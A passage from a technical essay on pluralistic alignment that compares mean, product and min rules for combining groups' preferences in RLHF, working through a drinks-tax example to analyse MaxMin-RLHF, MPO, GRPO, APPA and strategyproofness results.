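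Developers could measure a group's absolute level of approval by asking raters whether they would accept an answer, as well as which answer they prefer. A group's acceptance rate runs from 0%, when no one accepts the answer, to 100%, when everyone does. Comparing these rates between groups still requires assuming that people in different groups mean the same thing by "accept", but that assumption is at least easy to state and debate.

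Bakker and colleagues' seven-point ratings recorded how much each participant agreed with a statement, but converting the ratings into pairs discarded that information. A participant who rated three statements 7, 5 and 3 contributes the same pairs as one who rated them 5, 3 and 1, although the first disagrees with one statement and the second with two. To combine the resulting scores, Bakker and colleagues assume "for simplicity" that they are comparable between people. This assumption may be another reason why their min rule didn't raise the lowest agreement.

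### Choosing a zero point and a unit

If only comparisons are available, the developer has to choose a zero point. One option is to measure each group's gain over the reference policy by sampling several answers from that policy, averaging the group's scores for them, and subtracting that average from the group's score for a new answer. Any constant added to all of a group's scores then cancels out. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) does something equivalent by requiring every reward to have the same average value under a known base policy.

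This removes the arbitrary constant but makes the result depend on how well the reference policy already serves each group. The next table applies the method to the vague and two-sided answers, with two starting points.

| Reference policy's average score (L, R) | Gains from C, vague | Gains from D, two-sided | Choice of the min and product rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.30, 0.25 | D |
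| 0.20, 0.40 | 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.05 | C |

Whether the reference policy leans towards L or R, answers A and B leave one group worse off than it does, so neither rule picks them. Both rules choose D, which L prefers, if the reference policy leans towards L, and C, which R prefers, if it leans towards R. The group that was already doing better gets the answer it prefers, because the method takes that group's advantage as given instead of correcting it. A developer who worries that the original model favours one party therefore has reason to be wary of using that model as the benchmark.

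Another option is to rescale each group's scores so that its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. This sets both the zero point and the unit. Alamdari and colleagues rescale over all possible policies in their setting, and Halpern and colleagues assume scores between 0 and 1 in part of their analysis. With open-ended text, nobody can list every possible answer, so the range depends on which answers a developer samples.

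In the drinks-tax example, the min rule still picks C after rescaling if all four answers are in the sample. If the sample lacks B, C becomes the worst answer for L and its score for L drops to 0. D's scores become 0.44 for L and 0.88 for R, so the min rule picks D. Removing B, which the rule would never have chosen, therefore changes the result. This violates Shilov and colleagues' axiom that only the scores of the two answers should matter. Rescaling also gives a group with mild preferences the same range as a group with a lot at stake.

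Alamdari and colleagues prefer voting rules that use only each person's ranking of the policies, because such rules don't depend on the zero point or unit of any group's scores. But these rules ignore how much better one policy is than another.

### Satisfying each group on average or in every answer

A policy can give different answers to the same prompt, so there are two ways to apply the min rule to it. If E stands for the average over the policy's answers, they are:

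- minimum of the averages: min over groups of E[u(group, answer)]
- average of the minimums: E[min over groups of u(group, answer)]

If the chatbot chooses a side at random, arguing for the tax half the time and against it the other half, each group's average score is (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525, so the minimum of the averages is also 0.525. This is higher than the vague answer's 0.50, even though every answer fails one side. The average of the minimums is only 0.10, because each answer's lower score is 0.10.

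The best policy also differs. Ignoring the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the minimum of the averages gives the two-sided answer 77% of the time and the argument against the tax 23% of the time, so both groups average 0.564. The argument against the tax compensates group R for the two-sided answer's slight lean towards L. This policy never gives the vague answer, which is the only answer the best policy gives under the average of the minimums. So whether the min rule leads to vagueness can depend on whether a developer takes the averages or the minimums first. The order makes no difference for the mean rule.

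A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi helps to explain the disagreement. As *The Sign Estimator* (2025) states it, the theorem assumes that both individuals' and society's preferences between uncertain prospects follow the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of people's utilities, which amounts to the mean rule. The theorem does not specify how to put those utilities on a common scale.

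The two versions of the min rule violate different conditions of the theorem. Under the expected-utility axioms, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes can't be better than both, but the minimum of the averages gives A and B 0.10 each and the coin toss between them 0.525. The average of the minimums follows those axioms but can rank one option above another even when every group is indifferent between them. If some answer reliably scored 0.525 with both groups, each group would be indifferent between that answer and the coin toss, yet the rule would give the answer 0.525 and the coin toss 0.10.

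The average of the minimums better suits a developer who wants each answer to be acceptable to both sides, even though it chooses the vague answer in this example. The coin toss is arguably fair, since each side has an equal chance of getting the answer it wants. It also resembles distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer as often as a population would. But a resident who asks only once may well get a one-sided argument.

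Published methods differ on this point, as the next table shows.

| Work | Rule | What the rule combines |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Isoelastic family | Each person's score for a single statement |
| Park and colleagues | Log-sum-exp | Scores for each answer |
| Srewa and colleagues, *APPA* | Log-sum-exp with adaptive weights | Scores for each answer |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Min | Each group's average over prompts and answers |
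| Zhong and colleagues | Mean, product or min | Each group's average over prompts |
| Xiong and Singh | Isoelastic family | Averages over prompts and answers, less the KL penalty |

Combining the scores for each answer makes training simpler, because the result is an ordinary reward that a standard optimiser can use unchanged. Xiong and Singh explain an even easier method for weighted means. A developer who already has the best policy for each reward can raise each policy's probability for an answer to the power of its weight, multiply the results, and rescale the products to sum to one. This works because adding rewards corresponds to multiplying probabilities, but it fails for other rules. For those, Xiong and Singh break the problem into a series of weighted means. They begin with a formula for each answer but solve a version that uses averages, which they describe as an alternative measure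 of performance.

Chakraborty and colleagues' objective averages over prompts as well as answers. A policy could therefore score well by siding with L on the drinks tax and with R on parking charges, even if it always gave the same answer to the same question. Zhong and colleagues' main analysis allows only one answer per prompt, which rules out the coin toss but not such trades between topics.

The same distinction affects how researchers report results. Srewa and colleagues combine rewards for each answer during training, but their main measures are the mean and the minimum of the groups' average scores, and a policy that alternated between partisan answers could do well on both. They also report a fairness index, which they calculate for each question before averaging:

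fairness = 1 / (1 + (standard deviation of the groups' scores / their mean)²)

This index is about 0.60 for drinks-tax answers A and B, 0.95 for D and 1 for C, so it would detect the alternating policy. But it would give a perfect 1 to an answer that both groups scored at 0.10, because it measures only how equal the scores are.

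## MaxMin-RLHF: training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues were the first to fully state the min rule as a training method. Bakker and colleagues had used it only to choose among finished drafts. MaxMin-RLHF instead trains the policy itself, repeatedly using the reward model of whichever group currently has the lowest average score. The argument for this starts with a theorem about how much each group loses under a single reward model.

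### What the impossibility theorem proves

Let F(u, π) be the usual training objective for group u: the group's average reward under policy π, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. Group u's own best policy, π(u), maximises this objective. The *alignment gap* is what the group loses when it gets the policy trained on everyone's pooled choices instead:

alignment gap = F(u, π(u)) − F(u, π(pooled))

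Chakraborty and colleagues state that this gap is at least

λ × ε × (1 − η(u)) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

The terms are as follows:

- η(u) is the group's share of the choices.
- ε measures how distinctive the group is. With two groups, it is the difference between their probabilities of picking answer A over B. With more, it is how much further group u is from some comparison group than any other group is.
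- β is the weight of the KL penalty.
- D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that the reward model uses to describe an answer, and λ measures how much those features vary in the direction where they vary least.
- L is the inverse of the smallest probability that the policy gives to any answer.

The bound is therefore larger for groups that are small and distinctive. In the earlier example, an 80% majority and a 20% minority each pick their favourite 90% of the time. Here ε is 0.8, so ε × (1 − η) is 0.64 for the minority and 0.16 for the majority.

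The published formula mistakenly leaves the factor ε × (1 − η) unsquared, although the last step of the proof squares a quantity that includes it. The factor is below 1, so squaring it makes the bound smaller. For the minority, the factor falls from 0.64 to 0.41. The corrected proof still shows that the gap is above zero. But the bound gives little information about the gap's size, because a language model gives some answers a probability very close to zero, which makes L very large.

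An identity in *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) leads to an exact formula:

alignment gap = β × KL(π(pooled) ‖ π(u))

In the 80/20 example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that starts at even odds, the pooled policy gives the majority's answer 74% of the time. The majority's best policy would give it 90% of the time, and the minority's would give it 10%. The pooled policy falls short of each group's best policy by 0.10 reward points for the majority and 1.16 for the minority.

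The exact formula also limits what the "impossibility" result shows. It holds for any policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, and the divergence is zero only when the two policies are identical. If two groups have different best policies, every single policy therefore leaves a gap for at least one of them. The theorem proves that a pooled reward model fails a distinctive group, but not that some other single policy can please groups who want opposite things. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models aren't enough by themselves, since the goal is still one model for everyone, and they adopt the min rule as a principle of fairness.

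### The training loop

MaxMin-RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

(lowest group average reward) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The procedure is short:

1. Fit a reward model to each group, using expectation-maximisation if the groups have no labels.
2. Estimate each group's average reward under the current policy, by scoring a sample of its answers.
3. Pick the group with the lowest average.
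4. Update the policy on that group's reward model, with the KL penalty, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far the policy moves in one update.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

In the town divided over the drinks tax, suppose the policy's answers have an average reward of 0.56 for supporters (group L) and 0.50 for opponents (group R). The next update uses only R's reward model. Once R's average overtakes L's, the updates switch to L. If neither group stays behind permanently, the policy moves back and forth around the point where the two averages are equal, and the share of updates each group receives acts roughly like a weight on its reward.

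The paper includes no proof that this loop converges to the best policy. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* that similar alternating methods for training under safety constraints don't necessarily converge.

### The optimum is a weighted average

The best policy has a simple form, which follows in three steps.

First, the lowest of several numbers is also the lowest weighted average of them, because the way to make a weighted average as small as possible is to put all the weight on the smallest number. The problem therefore becomes a game. One player chooses the policy to maximise the following quantity, and an opponent chooses the groups' weights w(u), which sum to one, to minimise it:

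Σ w(u) × (average reward of group u) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

Second, the minimax theorem lets the players move in either order without changing the result. It applies because the quantity is linear in the weights and concave in the policy. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) and *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) both rely on swapping the order in this way.

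Third, if the opponent moves first, the weights are fixed by the time the policy player chooses. What remains is ordinary RLHF with the combined reward r(w) = Σ w(u) × r(u). Its solution has the same exponential form as before, and the value of that solution is

V(w) = β × average over prompts of log E[exp(r(w)/β)]

where E averages over the reference policy's answers. The opponent picks the weights that make V smallest. At that point, every group with a positive weight has the same average reward, and any group with zero weight does at least as well.

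For the drinks tax, suppose β = 0.1 and the reference policy gives each of the four answers a quarter of the time. The weights are then 0.47 for L and 0.53 for R.

| Answer | L | R | Combined reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.502 | 25% | 18% |
| B: argues against it | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.548 | 25% | 29% |
| C: vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 25% | 18% |
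| D: two-sided | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.568 | 25% | 35% |

Training raises R's average from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowers L's from 0.56 to 0.54. The two-sided answer gains the most probability, and the vague one becomes less likely.

So MaxMin-RLHF amounts to the mean rule with specially chosen weights. The weights don't depend on group size, which removes the majority's advantage. But an answer gets no extra reward for being acceptable to both groups. Answer B becomes more common even though 90% of L would reject it, because MaxMin-RLHF takes the minimum of the groups' average rewards.

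The result also suggests ways to train with less computation. Huang and colleagues propose estimating the weights from a stored sample of scored answers from the reference policy, then training once on the combined reward. Wang and colleagues train one policy per objective, then multiply the policies together as Xiong and Singh describe. This last step needs no further reinforcement learning.

### When two groups want exactly opposite things

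Suppose that R's score for every answer is the negative of L's, and that both groups' scores average zero under the reference policy. Under any policy, at least one group's average is then zero or less. The KL penalty lowers the objective further for every policy except the reference policy, which scores exactly zero, so the best policy is the one that training started with.

If L's weight is w, the combined reward is (2w − 1) times L's reward. V is smallest at w = 1/2, where the two rewards cancel. The policy therefore learns nothing from MaxMin-RLHF about a question on which the groups share no preference. With an 80/20 split, a pooled reward model would instead move the policy towards the majority. If the reference policy already leaned towards L, MaxMin-RLHF would move it back towards balance.

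Real groups usually agree on something. Any two rewards can be divided into a shared part q, which is their average, and an opposed part s, which is half their difference:

r(L) = q + s, r(R) = q − s

The combined reward is then q + (2w − 1) × s. With equal weights, the s term is zero and the policy learns only what both groups like. On a political question, that might be accuracy, a fair account of each side, or careful wording that commits to nothing. Only the scores determine which of these the training favors.

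### Can one group receive all the weight?

Huang and colleagues state in an appendix that the solution to MaxMin-RLHF always puts all the weight on one group. If so, a developer could calculate V for each group alone, pick the group with the lowest value, and train only on that group's reward model.

The exactly opposed case contradicts this. Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers, which L scores +1 and −1 and R scores −1 and +1. With β = 1, V is 0.43 if either group has all the weight and 0 if each has half. Training on L's reward model alone would make the policy give L's preferred answer 88% of the time and lower R's average score from 0 to −0.76.

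The statement is true for a fixed policy, because a weighted average of fixed numbers is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest. But once the policy can respond to the weights, V is curved, and its lowest point can be where the weight is split. This is consistent with Huang and colleagues' own theorem that such functions are convex. The mistake doesn't affect their main method, which concerns safety constraints, and they leave the application to MaxMin-RLHF for future work.

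One group does receive all the weight if it would still be the worst off under its own best policy. This can happen when the KL penalty is so strong that the policy hardly changes. In the drinks-tax example, R gets all the weight once β exceeds about 3. Son and colleagues describe the opposite, with a strong penalty spreading the weights out. But their algorithm starts from equal weights, and a strong penalty makes its updates smaller, so the weights may not have moved far.

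The arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues point out that if one reward is lower than the others for every answer, the best policy depends largely on that reward. In the drinks-tax example, subtracting 1 from all of R's scores would make MaxMin-RLHF train for R alone, and the published algorithm has no step to prevent this.

To correct this, Wang and colleagues subtract β × log E[exp(r(u)/β)] from each group's rewards for a prompt, where E again averages over the reference policy's answers. Each group's objective then equals minus its alignment gap, so maximising the minimum objective across groups minimises the largest gap, which is arguably the goal that the impossibility theorem motivates. The corrected objective still assumes that a reward point means the same thing in every group.

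### Positive reviews and short reviews

Chakraborty and colleagues' smaller experiment used GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write film reviews. They constructed preferences for two groups. The majority, with 80% of the data, preferred whichever review a sentiment classifier rated as more positive, while the minority, with 20%, preferred the shorter one. Training on a single reward model produced very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, but MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

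These preferences don't conflict. A review that reads "Wonderful film, go and see it" satisfies both groups, and in the data, each group was nearly indifferent to what the other cared about. In the terms used above, the shared part of the rewards is large. The experiment shows that MaxMin-RLHF can stop a policy from neglecting a minority's preference when satisfying it barely lowers the majority's reward. It didn't test cases where one group's gain is the other's loss.

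Pooling shouldn't entirely erase the minority's preference here, either. If two reviews are equally positive, the majority chooses at random and the minority picks the shorter one, so the shorter review wins 60% of the time and gets a reward advantage of 0.41. If two reviews are equally long, the more positive one wins 90% of the time and gets an advantage of 2.20. A single reward model would therefore reward both traits, but the reward for brevity is small enough that other pressures on length could overcome it.

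Wang and colleagues repeated the task with a newer model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, and 400 test prompts. Their single-reward policy failed in the other direction, neglecting positive sentiment. Their method, which solves the same max-min problem, did well on both goals and ended with weights of 0.386 for sentiment and 0.614 for brevity. Again, neither side gets all the weight, although their correction to the rewards makes a balanced result more likely.

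### Simulated users with opposed tastes

The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of preferences from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 simulated the users. It also compared each trained model's answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by one group's preference at a time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. The ratios give the mix of users whose preferences trained each single reward model, with group A as the majority.

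| Group and preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single, 1:1 | Single, 2:1 | Single, 6:1 | Single, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1A: a primary school pupil could easily understand it | 57.5 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 55.1 |
| P1B: only a PhD student in the field could understand it | 60.0 | 52.0 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 45.1 |
| P2A: concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 52.1 | 54.0 |
| P2B: very informative, with full background | 56.0 | 54.0 | 51.7 | 49.4 | 46.0 |
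| P3A: friendly, witty and funny | 57.8 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 58.1 | 56.0 |
| P3B: unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 | 45.0 |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of ten to one, the single-reward policies won only 45% to 46% of comparisons with the original model when judged by each minority's standard. MaxMin-RLHF won 56% to 60% by the same standards, and it did about as well as the single-reward policies for the majorities.

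The difference between 60.0% and 45.1% for P1B probably overstates the method's benefit, because MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal numbers of both groups. Compared with the single reward model trained on an even mix, which is a fairer baseline, MaxMin-RLHF gained 8.0 percentage points for P1B, 2.9 for P3B, 2.0 for P2B, and between 0.8 and 1.9 for the A groups. Every group gained, but most of the gains are small for a test with 50 prompts. If each prompt counts as one comparison, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points.

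### How both opposed groups can win

A single MaxMin-RLHF policy can sometimes please both people who want answers for a child and people who want answers that only a PhD student could follow. Its win rates with the two judges add up to 117.5% for P1, 110.5% for P2 and 113.3% for P3. If the two judges wanted exactly opposite things and saw the same answers, every win with one would be a loss with the other, and the win rates would add up to 100%. Leaving ties aside, both judges must have preferred the new answer in at least 17.5% of the P1 comparisons.

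The most likely explanation is that training also improved the answers in ways both judges value. If the original model's answer is wrong, incomplete or off topic, both may prefer a better one regardless of its style. Jang and colleagues' results support this. They also trained a model, based on the earlier Tulu-7B, with ordinary RLHF on GPT-4's choices of the generally better answer, and tested it on all eight combinations of the P1, P2 and P3 preferences, so that every preference appeared as often as its opposite. A model that had changed only in style should win about half of these comparisons, but this one won 55.5% against its original version, and 53.4% when human crowdworkers judged. MaxMin-RLHF's average win rates across each pair, from 55.3% to 58.8%, are not much higher.

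Jang and colleagues' data collection may have strengthened the shared part of the rewards. They generated both candidate answers with the user's preference in the prompt, so a user who wanted PhD-level text usually chose between two attempts at it, and the choice depended partly on which attempt was better. Chakraborty and colleagues reused this dataset, so their two reward models could have learned much of the same information about quality.

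With the single-reward policies, the shared gain shrinks as one group outnumbers the other. The two groups' win rates add up to about 108% with an even mix of users but only 100% to 101% at ten to one, where the majority's gain roughly equals the minority's loss. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have kept the policy on improvements that both groups valued. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the method can reconcile a real conflict, and none of the six preferences concerns a political or moral question.

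### Later tests of the method

The min rule protects the group with the lowest estimated reward, so it depends on a good estimate. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested what happens when a group supplies very little data by repeating the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share fell. The two groups came close to parity only when that share was about 20%, as in the original experiment.

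Their alternative keeps the min rule but changes the reward models. A shared layer learns from everyone's choices which features of an answer matter, and each group's data determine only the weight that group gives each feature. The table compares the minority's average score under the two methods in two further tasks. In the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted mostly positive ones. In the mathematics task, the majority mainly wanted short solutions, while the minority mainly wanted solutions that proceed through guiding questions.

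| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

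The last row gives the score of a max-min policy trained on the true rewards instead of estimates. MaxMin-RLHF scores well below this even with a 20% minority, which means much of the loss comes from the reward models, not the min rule. The shared layer helps most when data are scarce, and in the mathematics task it does slightly worse than separate reward models once the minority reaches 15%. MaxMin-RLHF also scored lower on that task with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, which suggests that results vary a lot between training runs.

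Son and colleagues apply the max-min objective without retraining the policy. As the model writes, it generates several candidates for the next block of text, and a separate predictor for each objective estimates how well the finished answer would score. The algorithm finds the objective weights least favourable to those candidates, then keeps the candidate with the highest weighted score. Because it recalculates the weights for every block, it rules out the trade-offs between topics that MaxMin-RLHF allows. They report higher worst-case rewards than the methods they compared, with up to ten objectives. However, their objectives are qualities such as helpfulness and safety, not the preferences of different people.

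Wang and colleagues ran MaxMin-RLHF as a baseline on a newer model, Qwen 2.5-7B, with reward models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. At β = 0.1, MaxMin-RLHF won 56.1% of comparisons on harmlessness, 51.4% on humour and 44.6% on helpfulness. At β = 0.5, it won 46.1% on helpfulness. The judges therefore rated the trained model less helpful than the original at both settings, even though the method trains for the worst-off objective.

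The exact optimum shouldn't do this, as measured by the reward models' own scores. Wang and colleagues standardised those scores, and if the reference policy averages zero on each, leaving it unchanged gives a minimum of zero, so the best policy can't average below zero on any of them. Either the training loop didn't reach the optimum, or the helpfulness reward model's scores didn't match the judges' views of what was helpful. The min rule is especially vulnerable to the second problem because most of its updates can be based on a single reward model, including that model's errors.

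## What the strict minimum costs, and softer rules

The min rule protects whichever group has the lowest score, regardless of the group's size or why its score is low. This helps a minority that a pooled reward model would underweight, but it also lets one tiny or badly measured group determine which answers everyone else gets.

### A veto for one resident in a hundred

Suppose a third group, Z, makes up 1% of residents in the town divided over the drinks tax. Its members want to abolish all council taxes and dislike almost any answer the chatbot could give. The table adds invented scores for Z to the earlier ones, and bold again marks each rule's choice.

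| Answer | L | R | Z | Mean | Product | Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.357 | 0.0019 | 0.02 |
| B: argues against it | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.377 | 0.0076 | **0.08** |
| C: vague | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.353 | 0.0150 | 0.06 |
| D: two-sided | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.05 | **0.400** | **0.0158** | 0.05 |

The min rule picks B because it raises Z's acceptance from 6% to 8%, even though 90% of L would reject it. The mean and product rules still pick D, even though they give Z the same weight as groups about fifty times its size. MaxMin-RLHF would give Z all the weight in training, because Z would remain the worst-off group even under the policy that suits it best.

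A low score can also come from an error in the reward model. Suppose ten groups would accept an answer equally often. Nine of their reward models estimate that rate exactly, and the tenth is as likely to err upwards as downwards. The tenth group then wrongly looks worst off half the time. If its reward model underestimates by 0.20, the minimum falls by 0.20 but the mean falls by only 0.02. Small groups supply the least data, so their reward models probably make the largest errors.

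The min rule also discards information at every training step. While R has the lowest score, a change that raises L's score and leaves R's the same earns no extra reward. A change that raises R's score by 0.01 and lowers L's by 0.20 counts as an improvement, provided L's score stays above R's.

### Gaining by exaggeration

With only L and R in the town, the min rule picks the vague answer, C. Suppose R now claims that only 5% of its members would accept each answer except B. The minimum is then 5% for A, C and D, and 10% for B, so the rule picks B. R's true acceptance of the chosen answer rises from 50% to 95%, and L's falls from 50% to 10%. If L exaggerates in the same way to favor A, all four answers tie at 5%, and the rule can't choose between them.

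The same lie works under the mean and product rules when the two groups have equal weight. But if L has 80% of the weight in the mean, R's lie fails and A still wins. The min rule doesn't account for group size, so R's lie could work whatever R's share of the population.

Raters who choose between two answers instead of giving scores can still exaggerate, by choosing as if they held more extreme views. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a training method *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by choosing dishonestly. They show mathematically that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor Zhong and colleagues' method for maximising average benefit is strategyproof. With Zhong and colleagues' method, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, reduce the average benefit almost to zero by feigning a strong preference about a feature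 of the answers that nobody cares about.

They also prove that with k raters, any fully strategyproof method, meaning one where no rater can gain by lying, can end up with only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, under which such a method must either always follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options. These are worst-case results and don't show how often real raters lie.

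Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that is approximately strategyproof under extra assumptions. Their method fits a reward model to each rater and takes the median of each parameter, with an allowance for uncertainty. A rater whose value is already above the median can't move the median by exaggerating further. However, if 80% of raters agree, the median is the majority's value, so the method resists exaggeration by giving up the protection for minorities that motivated the min rule.

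### What happens when a group splits

One fault of the mean, which the min rule avoids, is that a group can change the winning answer by splitting in two. Suppose L registers as two groups with identical views. The mean over three groups is now 0.667 for A, the argument for the tax, and 0.617 for D, the two-sided answer, so A replaces D although no resident has changed their mind. The minimum stays the same for every answer, because listing a score twice doesn't change the lowest score.

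Weighting each group by its size fixes the problem for the mean, because the two halves of L together have the same weight that L had, but it also restores the majority's advantage.

Splitting a group is sure to leave the minimum unchanged only when the new groups agree with each other. R's score of 0.45 for D, the two-sided answer, might be the average of 0.80 from moderates and 0.10 from an equal number of hardliners. If the hardliners become a separate group, D's minimum drops from 0.45 to 0.10. A faction that disagrees with the rest of its side can therefore gain a veto by being recognized as a separate group.

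### The egalitarian's reply

An egalitarian can answer that protecting a minority means giving it a veto. Under the mean rule, a small benefit to enough people can outweigh any harm to a few. The mean is also vulnerable to exaggeration, as the example above showed.

The egalitarian can deal with Z by measuring how much each group loses compared with its own favourite answer. Z's favourite scores only 0.08, so Z can lose no more than that under any answer. The largest loss for any group is 0.85 under A or B, 0.45 under C and 0.50 under D, so minimising the largest loss selects C again. Wang and colleagues' correction to MaxMin-RLHF follows similar logic. But Z may score every answer low because the chatbot has never written one that represents Z's view, and measuring only relative losses would hide that.

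To use some of the discarded information, a developer can break ties for the lowest score by comparing the second lowest. An improvement for L that leaves R unaffected then counts. This doesn't address near-ties or errors in the reward models. I think those errors are the most serious practical objection, because the developer may not know which group's scores are wrong.

### Reweighting groups by their training loss

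Softer methods keep every group involved in training and give more weight to those that are doing badly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this without a reward model. Their method, GRPO, is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm with the same initials. It builds on DPO, whose loss for one comparison is

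loss = −log σ(β × (gain of the chosen answer − gain of the rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the logarithm of its probability under the policy minus the logarithm of its probability under the reference policy. GRPO adds the rater's group to the prompt and then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a comparison at random from the data, and note which group it came from.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(step size × loss), correcting for how much data the group has.
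3. Rescale all the weights so that they sum to one.
4. Update the policy on the comparison, in proportion to the group's new weight.

The multiplications accumulate, so a group's weight reflects its losses throughout training. Suppose there are two equal groups whose losses stay at 0.3 and 0.9, and each update multiplies a group's weight by exp(0.5 × loss). After one update each, the weights move from 50:50 to 43:57, and after five they reach 18:82. The better-served group still has some weight, whereas a strict minimum would ignore it from the start. Ramesh and colleagues also prove that the procedure converges when training changes only the model's last layer.

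Ramesh and colleagues tested a version of their method with a different loss on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It improved accuracy for the worst-served country over ordinary training, mainly by giving more weight to two countries that the model had fitted poorly from the start. But the training data treated each country's most popular option as the winner, so a country that split 51 to 49 looked the same as a unanimous one. They acknowledge that such methods can harm the average or best-served group, and they offer a setting that trades worst-case against average performance.

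GRPO includes the group in the prompt, so the policy can learn to argue for the tax when the user belongs to L and against it when the user belongs to R. The policy isn't trained to find an answer that both sides accept. The weights only determine how much training effort each group receives.

A high loss also doesn't necessarily mean a group is badly served. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that limiting the largest loss doesn't bring each group close to its own best possible result. For example, if a group's members split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers, even a perfect prediction leaves a loss of 0.67. A group that splits 90 to 10 has a best possible loss of 0.33. If the policy wrongly treats the second group as split 60 to 40, its loss is 0.55, still below the first group's. GRPO would keep favouring the first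 group, even though that group's loss can't fall any further.

### Combining finished policies

Wang and colleagues' method, MPO, has the same strict goal as MaxMin-RLHF but uses the shortcut described earlier, multiplying finished policies together after raising each to the power of its weight. The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round, it samples several answers to a new prompt from the reference policy, uses them to estimate how the corrected max-min objective changes with each weight, and adjusts the weights accordingly. The final weights are the averages over all rounds.

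Multiplying policies favours answers that aren't very unlikely under any of them. The next table shows this for the drinks tax, with β = 0.1, equal weights for simplicity, and a reference policy that gives each answer a quarter of the time.

| Answer | L's own policy | R's own policy | Average of the two | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax | 91.5% | 0.02% | 45.7% | 22.6% |
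| B: argues against it | 0.02% | 98.2% | 49.1% | 22.6% |
| C: vague | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 17.6% |
| D: two-sided | 7.5% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 37.2% |

The two-sided answer becomes the most common, although both original policies rarely give it. The vague answer also rises from about 1% to 18%, for the same reason.

In the test with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, Wang and colleagues compared MPO with MaxMin-RLHF and with Reward Soups, which averages the separately trained models with equal weights. The table gives each method's lowest win rate against the original model across the three objectives.

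| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MPO | 46.3% | 53.1% |
| Reward Soups | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6% | 46.1% |

MPO did best at both settings, but at β = 0.1 its answers lost to the original model's on helpfulness more often than they won. The weight for humour was close to zero at that setting because the harmlessness policy already scored well on humour. None of these objectives represents the preferences of a social group. MPO also needs memory for all the separate policies, and adding a group means recalculating the weights.

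### Weighting groups by their past rewards

Srewa and colleagues' APPA gives more weight to groups whose rewards have been low so far. Each group's reward comes from PluralLLM, the survey predictor described earlier. A training round then works as follows:

1. Update each group's history to 0.8 × its old history + 0.2 × its average reward in this round.
2. Set each group's weight in proportion to exp((1 − history) / 0.1), using the history from before the round.
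3. Combine the groups' rewards for each answer as log(average of exp(weight × reward)). If rewards are already nearly equal across groups, with a fairness index of at least 0.99, use the plain mean instead.
4. Update the policy on the combined reward with PPO and the usual KL penalty.

If L's history is 0.80 and R's is 0.70, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. For the drinks-tax scores, step 3 then gives 0.42 to B, the argument against the tax, and 0.26 to both C and D. So once R has fallen a little behind, APPA scores R's partisan answer higher than either compromise. When R catches up, the weights move back. APPA can therefore balance the groups over time without making any single answer acceptable to both, so it is a poor choice if every answer needs both sides' approval.

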